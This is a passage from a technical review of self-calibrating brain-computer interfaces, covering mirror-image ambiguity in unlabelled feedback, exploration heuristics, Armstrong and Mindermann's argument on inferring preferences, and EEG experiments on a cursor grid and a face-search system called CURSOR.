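Suppose the list also includes a task for which every move is correct, such as "do whatever you like". Every signal then means "correct", so no signal ever has two meanings, and the task fits any record, whatever the teacher does. The exception is when each meaning can have only one signal, because a second signal then rules the task out.

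The PIN interface would have a similar problem if it always showed the digit 7 in yellow. The rule that users must have at least one button for each colour would help little. With two buttons, the interface could eliminate the 7 once the user had pressed both, since they cannot both mean yellow. With nine buttons, it would have to wait until the user had pressed all nine. It would be better to vary the colours so that no digit always has the same one.

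With continuous signals, whether the machine chooses a degenerate task depends on how it scores coherence. Classification accuracy is a poor choice, because a classifier that always outputs "correct" predicts every label of such a task perfectly. The pseudo-likelihood that Grizou and colleagues use is safer, because it measures how well the decoder predicts the signals themselves. In the earlier example, signals fall on the expected side of a scale 80% of the time. If half the moves are correct, a task that labels them all "correct" mixes the two kinds of signal and scores about 0.5 per signal. That is no better than a task with unrelated labels, and the true task soon scores higher. The pseudo-likelihood is less reliable when nearly all the signals have the same meaning, because mixing in a few others barely lowers the degenerate task's score.

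### Choosing between mirror images

To tell mirror-image tasks apart, the machine needs information beyond the signals and its own steps. In the EEG grid experiment, the cursor's goal-reached display provides this. If the cursor shows its concentric circles in the middle of the grid, the display is wrong whether the target is the top-left or the bottom-right corner. The steps alone provide no such point of agreement between the two tasks. Iturrate and colleagues relied on this action to separate symmetric targets, but warn that symmetric tasks will be hard to distinguish in general.

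This remedy assumes that a person's brain responds to misplaced circles much as it does to a step in the wrong direction, because the decoder has only one class for "wrong". This may not hold, since the two events look different on the screen and ErrPs vary from task to task. If the responses differed a lot, the display might not reveal which steps the person considered wrong. The remedy also takes time, since each display uses one of the machine's actions without moving the cursor.

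Iturrate and colleagues added a second safeguard based on the strength of the signals. EEG responses to errors have higher power on average than responses to correct moves. For each target $t$ and each meaning $k$, the machine calculates the average power of the signals, weighted by how probable it is that they have that meaning:

$$p_k(t) = \frac{\sum_{i} p(l=k \mid e_i,\theta_k)\; e_i^{\top} e_i}{\sum_{i} p(l=k \mid e_i,\theta_k)}$$

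Here $e_i^{\top} e_i$ is the sum of the squared features of signal $i$. The machine then multiplies the target's score by the ratio of the two averages, with $w$ for "wrong" and $c$ for "correct":

$$\bar P(D_M \mid t) = P(D_M \mid t)\;\frac{p_w(t)}{p_c(t)}$$

If two targets imply exactly opposite labels, this favours the one whose "wrong" signals are stronger.

The correction is fairly weak, so a small difference in power can tip the machine towards the right reading but cannot make it confident. Suppose the true target and its mirror image are perfectly tied, and errors produce 20% more power than correct moves. The true target's score then rises by a factor of 1.2 and its mirror image's score falls by the same factor, so the odds become 1.44 to 1. They do not grow as signals accumulate, because the machine applies the ratio only once. To reach the threshold of 0.9 from that tie, the odds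 must exceed 9 to 1, which requires errors to have more than three times the power of correct moves.

The correction would favour the wrong target if a person's responses to correct moves were stronger than their responses to errors. The difference may also be smaller at the start of a session, because a machine that has not yet identified the target makes many errors, and ErrPs were weaker when errors were common in the studies that Chavarriaga and colleagues reviewed. The correction is specific to brain signals, since there is no reason for a spoken "no" to be louder than a "yes".

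Another option is to give the machine a few signals whose meaning it already knows, as Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer did with their simulated robot. Without noise, one known signal is enough. If the machine in the T-shaped world knows that A means "correct", one move along the bar reveals the goal. With noisy signals, it would need a few more moves.

This assumes that the teacher uses the known signals as the designer expects. If a user shakes their head to mean "yes" but the designer assumed it meant "no", the machine will settle on the opposite interpretation with high confidence. EEG has no signal that everyone shares. A designer could obtain labelled examples by staging obviously wrong moves, but this would be a short calibration session.

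Other systems break the symmetry with known or assumed frequencies. P300 spellers use the known share of flashes that contain the user's letter, and some work on interaction-grounded learning assumes that random actions are mostly wrong.

### Choosing informative moves

Even when the tasks can be told apart, the machine has to make the moves that distinguish them. If it already has a decoder, the best moves are those for which the remaining tasks imply different labels. In the T-shaped world, these are moves left or right along the bar.

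This advice can fail without a decoder. A machine that has only moved along the bar has two opposite readings, and both predict a signal in cluster A for another move to the left. The readings differ in what that signal means, which the machine cannot observe. It should go to the trunk instead. A move down is "wrong" under both readings, but one predicts a signal in cluster B and the other a signal in cluster A.

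If the machine has instead moved only on the trunk, both goals come with the same decoder, so another move up teaches it little. But a move to the left is "correct" under one goal and "wrong" under the other, so the two goals predict signals in different clusters. As Grizou notes on his web page, reducing uncertainty about the task and reducing uncertainty about the signals often require opposite actions. A move is useful when the competing hypotheses predict different signals for it, whether the difference comes from the task or from the meanings of the signals.

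Computing this exactly would mean comparing the predicted distributions of all hypotheses for every action in every state, which Grizou and colleagues considered too expensive. They approximate it with signals that the machine has already received. For a past signal $e$ and a possible action $a$ in state $s$, the machine asks how probable $e$ would be as a response if the task were $t$. It calculates this probability, $J^t(s,a,e)$, in the same way as the factor for a single signal in the pseudo-likelihood. It then measures how much the answers vary across tasks:

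$$U(s,a \mid e) = \frac{\sum_t W^t\,\bigl(J^t(s,a,e) - \bar J\bigr)^2}{\sum_t W^t}$$

Here $\bar J$ is the weighted average of the $J^t$, and $W^t$ is the confidence in task $t$ that the machine also uses to decide when to stop. The weights reduce the effect of disagreement with a task that already has low confidence. Finally, the machine averages over a sample of past signals to get $U(s,a)$. Grizou and colleagues drew 20 signals at random.

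We can check the measure on the T-shaped world. Suppose the decoders give probability 0.8 to the expected cluster and 0.2 to the other, both goals have equal weight, and we ignore the confusion matrix and the teacher's mistakes. After moves along the bar only, the two decoders are opposites. For a further move to the left, a signal from A has probability 0.8 and a signal from B has probability 0.2 under both goals, so the variance is zero. For a move up the trunk, a signal from A has probability 0.8 under one goal and 0.2 under the other. The average is 0.5, so the variance is $0.3^2 = 0.09$, and it is the same for a signal from B. So $U$ is 0 for the bar and 0.09 for the trunk. After moves on the trunk only, $U$ is 0.09 for the bar and 0 for the trunk, so the machine should go to the bar.

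The most informative move may be several cells away. The machine therefore treats $U(s,a)$ as a reward, called an *exploration bonus*, and uses value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, to find a route that collects as much of it as possible. Once one task reaches the confidence threshold, the machine drops the bonus and heads for the target. If the decoder is known from the start, only uncertainty about the task remains, and the measure reduces to the one that Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer used in 2011.

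Because it relies on past signals, the machine cannot account for a kind of signal it has not yet received. The measure is also a heuristic, since the variance of the predictions is not the same as the amount of information a move will provide. An experiment is needed to show that it helps.

### Planned, greedy and random exploration

Grizou and colleagues compared four ways for a machine to choose its moves in their grid simulations, using the artificial signals with 30 features. The first method used the measure $U$, and the second considered only uncertainty about the task. The third was greedy and always headed for the currently most probable target. The fourth chose moves at random. The researchers counted how many moves the machine needed to identify the first target with each method.

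The machine that used $U$ needed the fewest moves. The greedy machine rarely separated the targets, probably because it makes only moves that are correct for the target it currently rates most likely. Once it reaches that target, it stays there, which is correct for that target and wrong for every other. It then keeps receiving the same kind of signal, which fits every hypothesis because it could mean "correct" every time or "wrong" every time.

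Using only the uncertainty about the task also worked less well than using $U$. This is consistent with the T-shaped world example, where a machine that did this would keep moving along the bar because the two goals conflict there.

Random moves did quite well. On an open grid, a randomly moving cursor goes in all directions and soon visits most of the cells, so it comes across both agreements and disagreements. Grizou also reports good results for a machine that was greedy half the time and random the other half.

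Grizou and colleagues expect planning to help more in a complex maze, though they left the effect of different worlds to future work. Their expectation seems plausible because random movement covers distance slowly. From the closed end of a corridor, a random walk takes about 400 moves on average to reach a cell 20 steps away. But the comparison supports $U$ only on a small grid, where random movement is hard to beat. It also measures only how fast each machine identified the target. All four switched to the greedy policy once they were confident, so the results don't show which method is best at carrying out a known task.

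### Inferring goals from behaviour alone

The problem of mirror images also arises when a machine tries to infer people's preferences from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two unknowns, a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The reward function measures how good each action is for the person in each state. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour is the policy $\pi = p(R)$.

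Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly, so it can predict what the person will do in any situation and further observation cannot help. They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any reward function $R$, the behaviour can be explained by pairing $R$ with a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is.

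They give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. She calls his bet. She may want to win money, and call because Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence makes her think he has them. Her goals in the two cases are opposite, but so are her beliefs about who will win, so both lead to the same action.

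Acting on the wrong goal can lead to bad outcomes. The *regret* of a policy is the difference between the best possible outcome and the outcome it achieves, according to the person's true reward function. Using a result from earlier work on corrupted rewards, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy the machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half the maximum possible regret. This is because the best policy for a reward function $R$ is the worst for $-R$. A policy's regrets under $R$ and $-R$ therefore add up to the maximum possible regret, so one of them must be at least half of it.

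### Why simplicity does not help

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then construct three explanations that are absurd but very simple:

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Produces $\pi$ whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | The person has no preferences |
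| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person always does exactly what they want |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The person always does what they like least |

Any explanation of the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce $\pi$, because applying the planner to the reward function gives $\pi$. So no explanation can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. The three in the table consist of $\pi$ and a few extra instructions, so they are close to the minimum complexity.

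Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation would be much longer, because it would have to describe the person's biases in detail. Irrelevant numbers can influence how much people are willing to pay for something, and a full explanation would have to cover why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as rational, so an explanation that follows one person's judgement contains information that is not in the behaviour. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples, not a proof.

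Their argument about opposite goals does not depend on the conjecture. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ does with $-R$. Then $-p$ with $-R$ produces the same behaviour as $p$ with $R$, and describing the new pair takes only two extra minus signs. This is the same label swap as before, with the planner in place of the code and the reward function in place of the task.

### Objections and replies

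One objection is that Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, which can express a few basic operations in short programs, such as applying a planner to a reward function and changing the sign of both. With this restriction, the result follows almost immediately, so the argument depends mostly on whether the restriction is fair. It seems fair for ordinary languages, where a short loop can find the best action.

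Explanations of similar complexity can still differ greatly in probability. If each additional bit halves an explanation's probability, a difference of ten bits makes one about a thousand times as probable as the other. So a simplicity rule could still favour $p$ and $R$ over their negatives, but the size and even the direction of that preference depend on small details of the language used to describe the explanations. The rule would also still favour the three absurd explanations if the sensible one is as long as Armstrong and Mindermann think.

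They also reply to several proposals for a better measure of simplicity. One is to count a program's running time as well as its length, since the second and third explanations in the table seem to require running $\pi$ once for every possible action. But the first explanation takes no longer to run than $\pi$ itself, and the other two can also be made fast if the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help either, because each of the three explanations has one trivial part.

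Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three. But using the first explanation in some states and the second in others could divide the complexity in any proportion. Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to think that a sensible explanation would be simpler than such a mixture.

A more promising idea is to look at how the person reaches a decision, though this works only if we know what the parts of the decision procedure represent. If we could see that Alice's procedure estimates her chances from the cards and calls when her chances are good, we would conclude that she wants the money. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that looking at the procedure could reveal more than behaviour alone. But a variable called "probability of winning" might represent something else, and the parts of a brain have no names, so we would again face the problem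 of unknown meanings.

Finally, people infer one another's goals all the time and often agree. We could probably find out what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann say people can do this because they share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that nobody can derive them from observation alone. They suggest looking for a small set of such assumptions that would let a machine learn the rest from data.

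### What self-calibrating interfaces assume

Self-calibrating interfaces avoid the general result because their designers make strong assumptions of this kind. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the task is the reward function, and the planner is the teacher's way of turning the task into signals. The designer fixes everything in the planner except the code by assuming that the teacher calls a move correct if it is right for the task, makes mistakes at a known rate, and uses the same code throughout. The designer also supplies a finite list of tasks, which does not include degenerate ones such as "do whatever you like".

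In the T-shaped world, we can rule out the right end only by assuming that the teacher uses the same code throughout. Otherwise, even after moves on both the trunk and the bar, the goal could still be the right end, with A meaning "correct" on the trunk and "wrong" on the bar. We reject this explanation because a single code is simpler than two. So simplicity can help once the designer has restricted the tasks and the planner, and Grizou's preference for simple colour maps is an example. But we cannot use it to choose between mirror-image tasks, because a code and its reverse are equally simple.

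These assumptions allow for odd teachers, such as one who always says "no" to good moves and "yes" to bad ones. This teacher would mislead a machine that interprets the words in their usual sense. A self-calibrating machine can treat the reversal as another code, as long as no two possible tasks are mirror images of each other and the machine has no built-in meaning for "no".

But the machine cannot correct a teacher whose judgement is consistently off. If someone wants the centre cell but always judges moves as though the target were the cell to its right, their signals are identical to those of someone who wants the right-hand cell, and the machine will choose that cell with full confidence. In the grid experiment, Iturrate and colleagues reduced this risk by telling the volunteers exactly which moves to judge as correct and showing them the target on the screen.

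## Experiments with EEG: error responses and remembered faces

Brain responses are a hard test of self-calibration because the responses to correct and wrong moves overlap heavily, and users cannot make them clearer on request. Most of the tests use the 5 by 5 grid, which has 25 possible targets. In a more recent test, the system searches for a face the person has in mind, without a list of possible targets.

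### The first online test

In *Calibration-Free BCI Based Control*, Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues (2014) had four people use a brain-computer interface (BCI) to teach the cursor through their error responses alone. Each person did five runs of 200 moves, with one move every three seconds and a new random target in each run. The system reached the required confidence in the right target in all 20 runs. This took 85 moves on average, or a little over four minutes, with a range of 47 to 157 moves. Earlier systems of this kind had needed between 300 and 600 labelled responses before the user could start.

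In this early form of the test by implied labels, the machine fitted a normal distribution to each of the two groups of signals that a target implied. It then calculated how much the distributions overlap, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient $\rho$, which is 0 if they do not overlap at all and 1 if they are identical. The overlap should be smallest for the true target. After every move, the machine multiplied each target's score by $1-\rho$:

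$$L_N(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\rho_i(t)\bigr)$$

Here $\rho_i(t)$ is the overlap for target $t$, calculated from all the signals up to move $i$. The machine accepted a target once that target had 99% of the total score.

Iturrate and colleagues later wrote that this method could fail because its estimates were overconfident. The formula may explain this, since the first signal affects every factor in the product and the machine therefore counts it again after each move. Suppose the overlap is 0.80 for one target and 0.82 for another, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each move then multiplies the odds in favor of the first target by 0.20/0.18, or about 1.11. After 44 moves the odds exceed 99 to 1, even if the overlaps have not changed.

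Despite the perfect result of the 20 runs, a wrong target could have reached the threshold before the right one in the same run. This is possible because every run continued to 200 moves, and Grizou and colleagues report the move at which the right target reached the threshold.

They also simulated longer sessions with recordings from ten people who had watched two different tasks in an earlier experiment. After each simulated move, the machine received one of the person's recorded responses to a move of that kind. When a fully trained decoder correctly read more than 75% of a person's responses, the machine generally got over 90% of the labels right. With good recordings, it identified more than 20 targets in 400 moves.

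To simulate a sudden change in the signals, the researchers switched to recordings from the other task after 400 moves. If a decoder trained on the first task could still decode over 70% of the new responses, the machine recovered and identified more than 20 targets in the next 400 moves. The machine kept only the latest 250 signals, so older ones gradually dropped out. The researchers suggest that starting from scratch may work better after more drastic changes.

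### Replayed recordings and conventional calibration

Grizou and colleagues then replaced the overlap score with the pseudo-likelihood, which has one factor per signal and does not reuse old factors. They tested it on recordings from the same earlier experiment. Each response was a list of 34 numbers from two electrodes, so the machine had to make at least 44 moves before it could compare any targets.

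The time to the first target depended strongly on recording quality, measured by how accurately a fully trained decoder could read the signals. In one run at 80% accuracy, the machine accepted its first target after 85 moves and its second after 134. With the best EEG recordings, above 90% accuracy, it completed about 20 targets in 500 moves, compared with more than 30 for artificial signals of similar quality.

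The researchers compared this with conventional calibration on 200, 300 or 400 labelled responses, 80% of them to correct moves. The calibrated decoders did not change afterwards. The table gives the percentage of first targets that were right.

| Accuracy of a fully trained decoder | Self-calibration | Conventional calibration (range over the three lengths) |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100% | 23–50% |
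| 60–70% | 100% | 31–41% |
| 70–80% | 100% | 32–55% |
| 80–90% | 100% | 53–57% |
| 90–100% | 100% | 73–76% |

The 100% in the top row probably means little. With artificial signals of the same quality, the machine rarely accepted a target. If it does the same with poor EEG, it has few chances to be wrong in this group.

The weak results of conventional calibration are more surprising: even with the best recordings, about a quarter of the first targets were wrong. One likely reason is that even 400 calibration responses include only 80 responses to errors, too few to estimate the covariance of 34 features reliably. A decoder fitted to so few examples can assign a very high probability to the wrong label.

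The calibrated decoders were fixed, though they could have kept learning from each accepted target, as the self-calibrating ones did. The comparison therefore combines the effect of skipping calibration with the effect of updating the decoder, and the second may account for much of the difference. After 200 calibration responses, the fixed decoder found about as many right targets in 500 moves as the self-calibrating one did, but it also accepted many wrong ones.

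Replayed recordings leave out the user's reaction to the machine, such as weaker ErrPs during its many early errors. Users may also change how they respond if they think the machine has misunderstood them. Grizou and colleagues called this an open question.

### Eight users online

Iturrate and colleagues tested the pseudo-likelihood with eight people and a live cursor. Each session had 500 moves and lasted about 50 minutes, including a rest after every ten moves. Whenever the cursor settled on a target, right or wrong, the experimenters gave the user a new target.

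The cursor took 165 moves on average to reach its first target, or about 16 minutes including rests. Later targets took about 60 moves each, because the machine could reuse the labels from earlier ones. In total, users averaged 6.88 correct targets and 1.50 incorrect ones.

For comparison, the researchers simulated a conventional calibration with the same person's recordings. They added labelled responses to the training data until the decoder's accuracy stopped rising, then used the decoder to control a simulated cursor with the rest of the recordings. They repeated this 100 times per user. The number of moves to the first target includes those used for calibration.

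| User | Moves to first target | Right | Wrong | Calibration responses, simulated | Moves to first target, simulated | Right, simulated | Wrong, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 16 | 2 | 213 | 240 | 10.33 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 131 | 9 | 1 | 246 | 287 | 5.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 265 | 3 | 1 | 190 | 324 | 1.78 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 232 | 2 | 2 | 101 | 337 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 132 | 5 | 3 | 234 | 318 | 2.60 | 0.02 |
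| 6 | 142 | 10 | 0 | 300 | 340 | 4.62 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 79 | 4 | 3 | 82 | 310 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 240 | 6 | 0 | 252 | 290 | 5.91 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 165 | 6.88 | 1.50 | 202 | 306 | 3.97 | 0.10 |

The averages don't show how much users differed. User 1 got 16 right targets, while user 4 got two right and two wrong. User 7 had the quickest first target, but three of that user's seven targets were wrong.

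Even so, the machine clearly learned something from every user. Of the 67 targets it settled on, 55 were correct, whereas random picks would have been right about one time in 25. The cursor's share of wrong moves also fell for every user before the machine had accepted a first target.

Three of the eight users had taken part in an earlier experiment on the same grid with conventional calibration, which took them 417 responses on average. The self-calibrating cursor reached about eight targets in the same number of moves. The researchers found no substantial difference between the two sessions in the shape of the brain responses or in decoding accuracy. The error rate was fixed at 30% during the earlier calibration but ranged from about 80% to below 10% in the self-calibrated sessions, so this is some evidence that the changing rate did no harm. But with only three people, moderate differences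 could easily have gone unnoticed, and Iturrate and colleagues say that more tests are needed.

### Accurate labels from an inaccurate decoder

In the simulated calibrations, the decoders classified 68.4% of single responses correctly on average. The self-calibrating machine assigned the right label to more than 90% of each user's responses, even for users whose responses a trained decoder classified with less than 60% accuracy.

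This is possible because the final labels come from the accepted target, not from each response separately. If the target is right, all the labels are too, however unclear the individual responses were.

A weak decoder mainly means that the machine needs more responses to find the target. At 68% accuracy, each response to a move on which two targets disagree shifts the odds between them by a factor of about 2.1, toward one or the other. After about eight such moves, the odds typically reach 9 to 1 in favour of the right target.

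The same calculation shows why it takes so long to separate neighbouring cells. The grid has 105 possible combinations of a cell and an action, made up of 80 steps and 25 goal-reached displays. If the two possible targets are the centre cell and the cell to its right, the verdict differs for only 12 of the 105. The machine would therefore need about 70 random moves to get eight informative ones. This rough estimate is close to the 60 moves that later targets took online.

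Neighbouring targets share most of their verdicts, so a machine that picks the wrong target can still label most responses correctly. If it accepted the cell to the right of the true target and had tried all the combinations equally often, it would mislabel about 11% of the responses. Label accuracy of 90% is therefore compatible with a fair number of wrong targets, and is a poor measure of how often the cursor went where the user wanted.

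The remaining mistakes reduced accuracy for three of the eight users. The researchers trained one decoder on the machine's labels and another on the true labels. For those three users, the decoder trained on the machine's labels was about 8 percentage points less accurate on average. For the other five, the two decoders were about equally accurate.

### Wrong targets and the simulated comparison

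About 18% of the targets reached online were wrong, compared with about 2.5% in the simulations. Iturrate and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The decoder is unstable during the first targets. The self-calibrating cursor also reaches more targets, so it has more chances to fail. And users may be confused when the cursor moves to gain information instead of heading for the goal.

A larger number of targets can't explain a higher percentage of wrong ones. Confusion doesn't explain the difference well either. The simulations used recordings from the same sessions, so if confusion made the responses harder to read, it should have affected the simulated decoder too. The remaining explanation is the unstable decoder, which Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues also consider a likely cause. One could test this by checking whether the wrong targets came mostly at the start of a session.

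Most of the wrong targets occurred with users who had poor signals. Only 3 of 44 targets were wrong for users 1, 2, 6 and 8, who also had the best results in the simulations, compared with 9 of 23 for the other four users.

The users split similarly on speed. After the first target, the self-calibrating cursor took between 23 and 52 moves per target for users 1, 2, 6 and 8. The simulated cursor took between 27 and 46 after calibration, about the same, so these users benefited mainly from skipping calibration. For users 3, 4, 5 and 7, the self-calibrating cursor took between 53 and 89 moves per target, while the simulated one took between about 100 and nearly 600. Self-calibration was much faster for them, but it was also much more likely to settle on a wrong target. A stricter threshold would probably have led to fewer targets and fewer mistakes.

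The simulated calibration was also quite short for some users. It ended when accuracy levelled off for five responses in a row, which took only 82 responses for user 7 and 101 for user 4. Both then reached fewer than one correct target on average. Their accuracy may have stopped rising because their signals were poor, but with 57 features per response, these were too few examples to train a good decoder. A longer calibration might have helped them, though it would have left fewer moves for control.

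The advantage of 6.88 correct targets over 3.97 depends partly on the length of the session, because calibration happens only once and took 202 of the 500 moves. Over several thousand moves, users with good signals would notice little difference.

How much the wrong targets matter depends on the application. If each wrong target cancelled out one right one, self-calibration would still be ahead, about 5.4 to 3.9. With a wheelchair, going to a single wrong destination could be worse than spending half an hour on calibration.

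Iturrate and colleagues suggest starting with a few minutes of conventional calibration, which would give the machine a reasonable first decoder and let the user get used to the task. Self-calibration would then keep the decoder up to date. This seems sensible for users with poor signals, but it gives up the goal of a device that works from the first move.

### From a list of targets to a space of faces

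On the grid, the machine can test every possible target because there are only 25. Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo (2025), in *Self-Calibrating BCIs*, extended the idea to a task with no list of possible targets. A person has a particular face in mind, and the computer has to find it from the person's EEG responses to other faces.

The faces come from an image generator trained on photographs of celebrities. The generator turns a list of 512 numbers into a picture of a face, and similar lists produce similar faces. We can therefore treat each face as a point in a 512-dimensional space and measure how different two faces are by the distance between their points.

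Participants first saw a target face and then a rapid series of 70 faces, two per second. They silently counted the pictures that showed the target person. Some pictures were close to the target in the space of faces and others were far from it. De la Torre-Ortiz and co-workers had previously found that the P300 varies with this distance. The EEG response therefore carries information about how close a picture is to the target, whereas an ErrP would only distinguish correct from wrong.

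The algorithm, CURSOR (an acronym), starts by supposing that the person has a certain face $h$ in mind. This gives every picture $z_i$ that the person has seen an implied distance:

$$d_i^h = \lVert h - z_i \rVert$$

These distances have the same role as the implied labels on the grid. CURSOR then trains a regression, a function that predicts a number, to estimate the distances from the EEG responses, and tests it on responses held back from training. The EEG should help to predict the distances if $h$ is the face the person has in mind, but not if $h$ is a very different face.

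### Why the smallest error can be misleading

Choosing the face with the smallest prediction error would favour faces far from everything the person has seen. Such a face is at nearly the same distance from all the faces seen, so a regression could ignore the EEG, always predict the average distance, and still make only small errors.

This effect can be large. Suppose the pictures lie in random directions around the true target, at distances spread evenly from 0 to 46. Always guessing the average distance to the target would give a typical error of about 13.3. For a hypothetical face extremely far away, always guessing the average would give an error of only about 1.2, because the distance to that face is noticeably affected only by differences along the line towards it, which is just one of 512 directions.

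If the EEG explains a sixth of the variation in the distances from the true target, the error falls from 13.3 to about 12.1, which is still ten times the error for the distant face. Ranking faces by error would therefore put the true target far behind.

Grizou and colleagues therefore compare each face with a version of itself in which the EEG carries no information. They keep the distances but shuffle the EEG responses among them, train a second regression on the shuffled pairs, and take the ratio of the two errors:

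$$S(h) = \frac{\text{error with shuffled responses}}{\text{error with the real responses}}$$

The error is the root-mean-square error. In the example, the true target scores 13.3/12.1, or about 1.10. The distant face scores about 1, since its error is 1.2 with or without the right EEG responses. CURSOR chooses the face with the highest score. Grizou and colleagues say that rescaling all the distances to the same spread would not be enough, because the shape of their distribution would still differ between hypothetical faces.

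The problem of mirror images can also occur in this space. Suppose all the pictures lay on a straight line from the target to a very different face at a distance of 46. A picture at distance $d$ from the target would be at distance $46 - d$ from the other face. A regression that can predict one distance can predict the other equally well, so the two faces would get the same score. To avoid this, the pictures have to lie in several directions from the target.

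### How well CURSOR found the faces

Grizou and colleagues collected 9,234 usable responses from 29 people. Each response is a list of 203 numbers summarising the voltage at 29 electrodes in seven time windows. In the first test, CURSOR ranked 60 candidate faces, including the target, spread evenly over distances from 0 to 46. The researchers repeated the test for 17 target faces, with ten versions of the data for each, and compared three kinds of regression with two controls.

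| Method | Correlation between score and distance from the target | Average rank of the target among 60 | Distance of the top-ranked face from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | −0.77 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| Support vector regression | −0.69 | 16.0 | 6.8 |
| Neural network | −0.32 | 21.7 | 12.1 |
| Control: shuffled responses | −0.01 | 27.1 | 20.9 |
| Control: always predict the average | 0.01 | 27.9 | 22.0 |

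The correlation is negative because a good score should go with a small distance. An average rank of 6.6 is better than it may seem, because the candidates are so closely spaced that the target's six nearest neighbours lie within about 5 units of it. The controls show that the choice of pictures does not by itself reveal the target.

As on the grid, individual responses are hard to decode. A neural network with settings tuned on the true distances had an error of 0.91, where guessing the average gives about 1, so it explained only about a sixth of the variation. Ranking still works because the score combines thousands of responses.

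A regression that predicts the true distances better does not necessarily rank faces better. Tuning support vector regression reduced its error but weakened the correlation from −0.69 to −0.45 and worsened the target's average rank from 16 to 43, which is worse than chance. The tuning used only the true distances, but ranking also depends on how well the regression fits the false ones. Grizou and colleagues do not have a full explanation. Choosing a regression method is difficult for a self-calibrating system because it has no true distances to tune or check the regression with.

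In the second test, CURSOR had to search for the face without being given candidates. To save computing time, the researchers reduced the EEG responses from 203 numbers to 20 and the space of faces from 512 dimensions to 10. An evolutionary search algorithm then proposed faces, scored them and concentrated on the most promising region. After 1,000 iterations, the best face was 0.93 units from the target on average, compared with more than 22 for the controls.

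To interpret these distances, the researchers showed 53 people a target face for 1.5 seconds, then showed it beside another face for half a second and asked which was the target. At a distance of 1.6, the judges were wrong 50% of the time, the same as guessing. At 3.6 they were wrong 38% of the time, and at 16.3 only 4%. By this measure, the faces from the search were indistinguishable from the targets. However, the judges saw faces at set distances from the targets, not the faces that CURSOR had found. They also had only half a second to look, and might have noticed smaller differences with more time.

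### Pictures that no participant saw

The participants had seen pictures related to many targets, but CURSOR needs data for a single target. Grizou and colleagues therefore kept all 9,234 EEG responses and replaced the picture paired with each one. For example, if someone had responded to a picture 12 units from their target, the researchers generated a new picture 12 units from the chosen target and paired it with that response.

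The test therefore assumes that a response depends on a picture's distance from the target and not on its direction from the target. A real response might also depend on whether the face differs in age, hair or expression, since people may notice some of these differences more than others, and distance in the generator's space may not reflect this. The new data leave out such effects, so they cannot be used to test whether the effects would mislead CURSOR.

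The new data also combine about 318 responses from each of 29 people as though they all came from one person. At two pictures per second, a single user would have to watch for 77 minutes without a break to produce 9,234 responses, and the P300 may weaken with so much repetition. Grizou and colleagues call the amount of data a major limitation and suggest choosing the pictures more cleverly. They haven't tested whether CURSOR works with one person's data, or whether what it learns from one person applies to another.

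Choosing the pictures is difficult because those close to the target are the most useful, and the target's location is unknown. To test how much the search depends on these pictures, the researchers removed the closest ones from the data. The search still came within 5 units of the target when they removed every picture within 10 units of it, but not when they removed more. When they removed pictures at random instead, 2,047 responses were enough for a similar result. In an actual session, the machine would have to start with pictures from all over the space and gradually move closer to the target, which nobody has yet shown it can do with live EEG.

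The reduction to ten dimensions may also have made the search easier. The search could get no closer to a face than the nearest point within those dimensions. Grizou and colleagues chose them by applying principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, to face data. If that data included the pictures generated around the target, the chosen dimensions may have favoured the right region from the start. The controls failed in the same ten dimensions, so the EEG was necessary to find the target, but the search might be much harder in all 512. The researchers acknowledge that the reduction may bias the results.

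All the faces came from one generator, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of pictures. Still, CURSOR shows that implied labels can be distances in a continuous space, and that a weak relation between EEG and distance can be enough to identify a target when there is a lot of data.

### Recent work with labelled signals

Independent replications of the grid experiment are hard to find. Most other recent work on ErrPs still uses labelled training data. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) describes a simulated or physical task in which a robot arm with seven joints learns to reach past obstacles. ErrPs sped up its learning, but the decoders had been trained beforehand. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) notes that many such systems are hard to deploy widely because they still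 need to be calibrated for each user or have their decoders adapted during use.

Haxel, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) use the term "calibration-free" in a different sense in *EDAPT*. They first train a decoder on recordings from many other people, then adapt it to the new user by supervised training during use. This removes the separate calibration session, but supervised training still requires knowing the true meaning of the new user's signals.

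## Spellers that use known facts about the stimuli

The designer of a P300 speller decides what flashes and when, and so knows a good deal about what the user's brain signals mean before the user has written anything. The usual screen shows 36 characters in six rows and six columns. The rows and columns flash one at a time in random order, and only the two that contain the wanted character evoke a P300. The wanted character is the task, and each signal means either "target" or "non-target".

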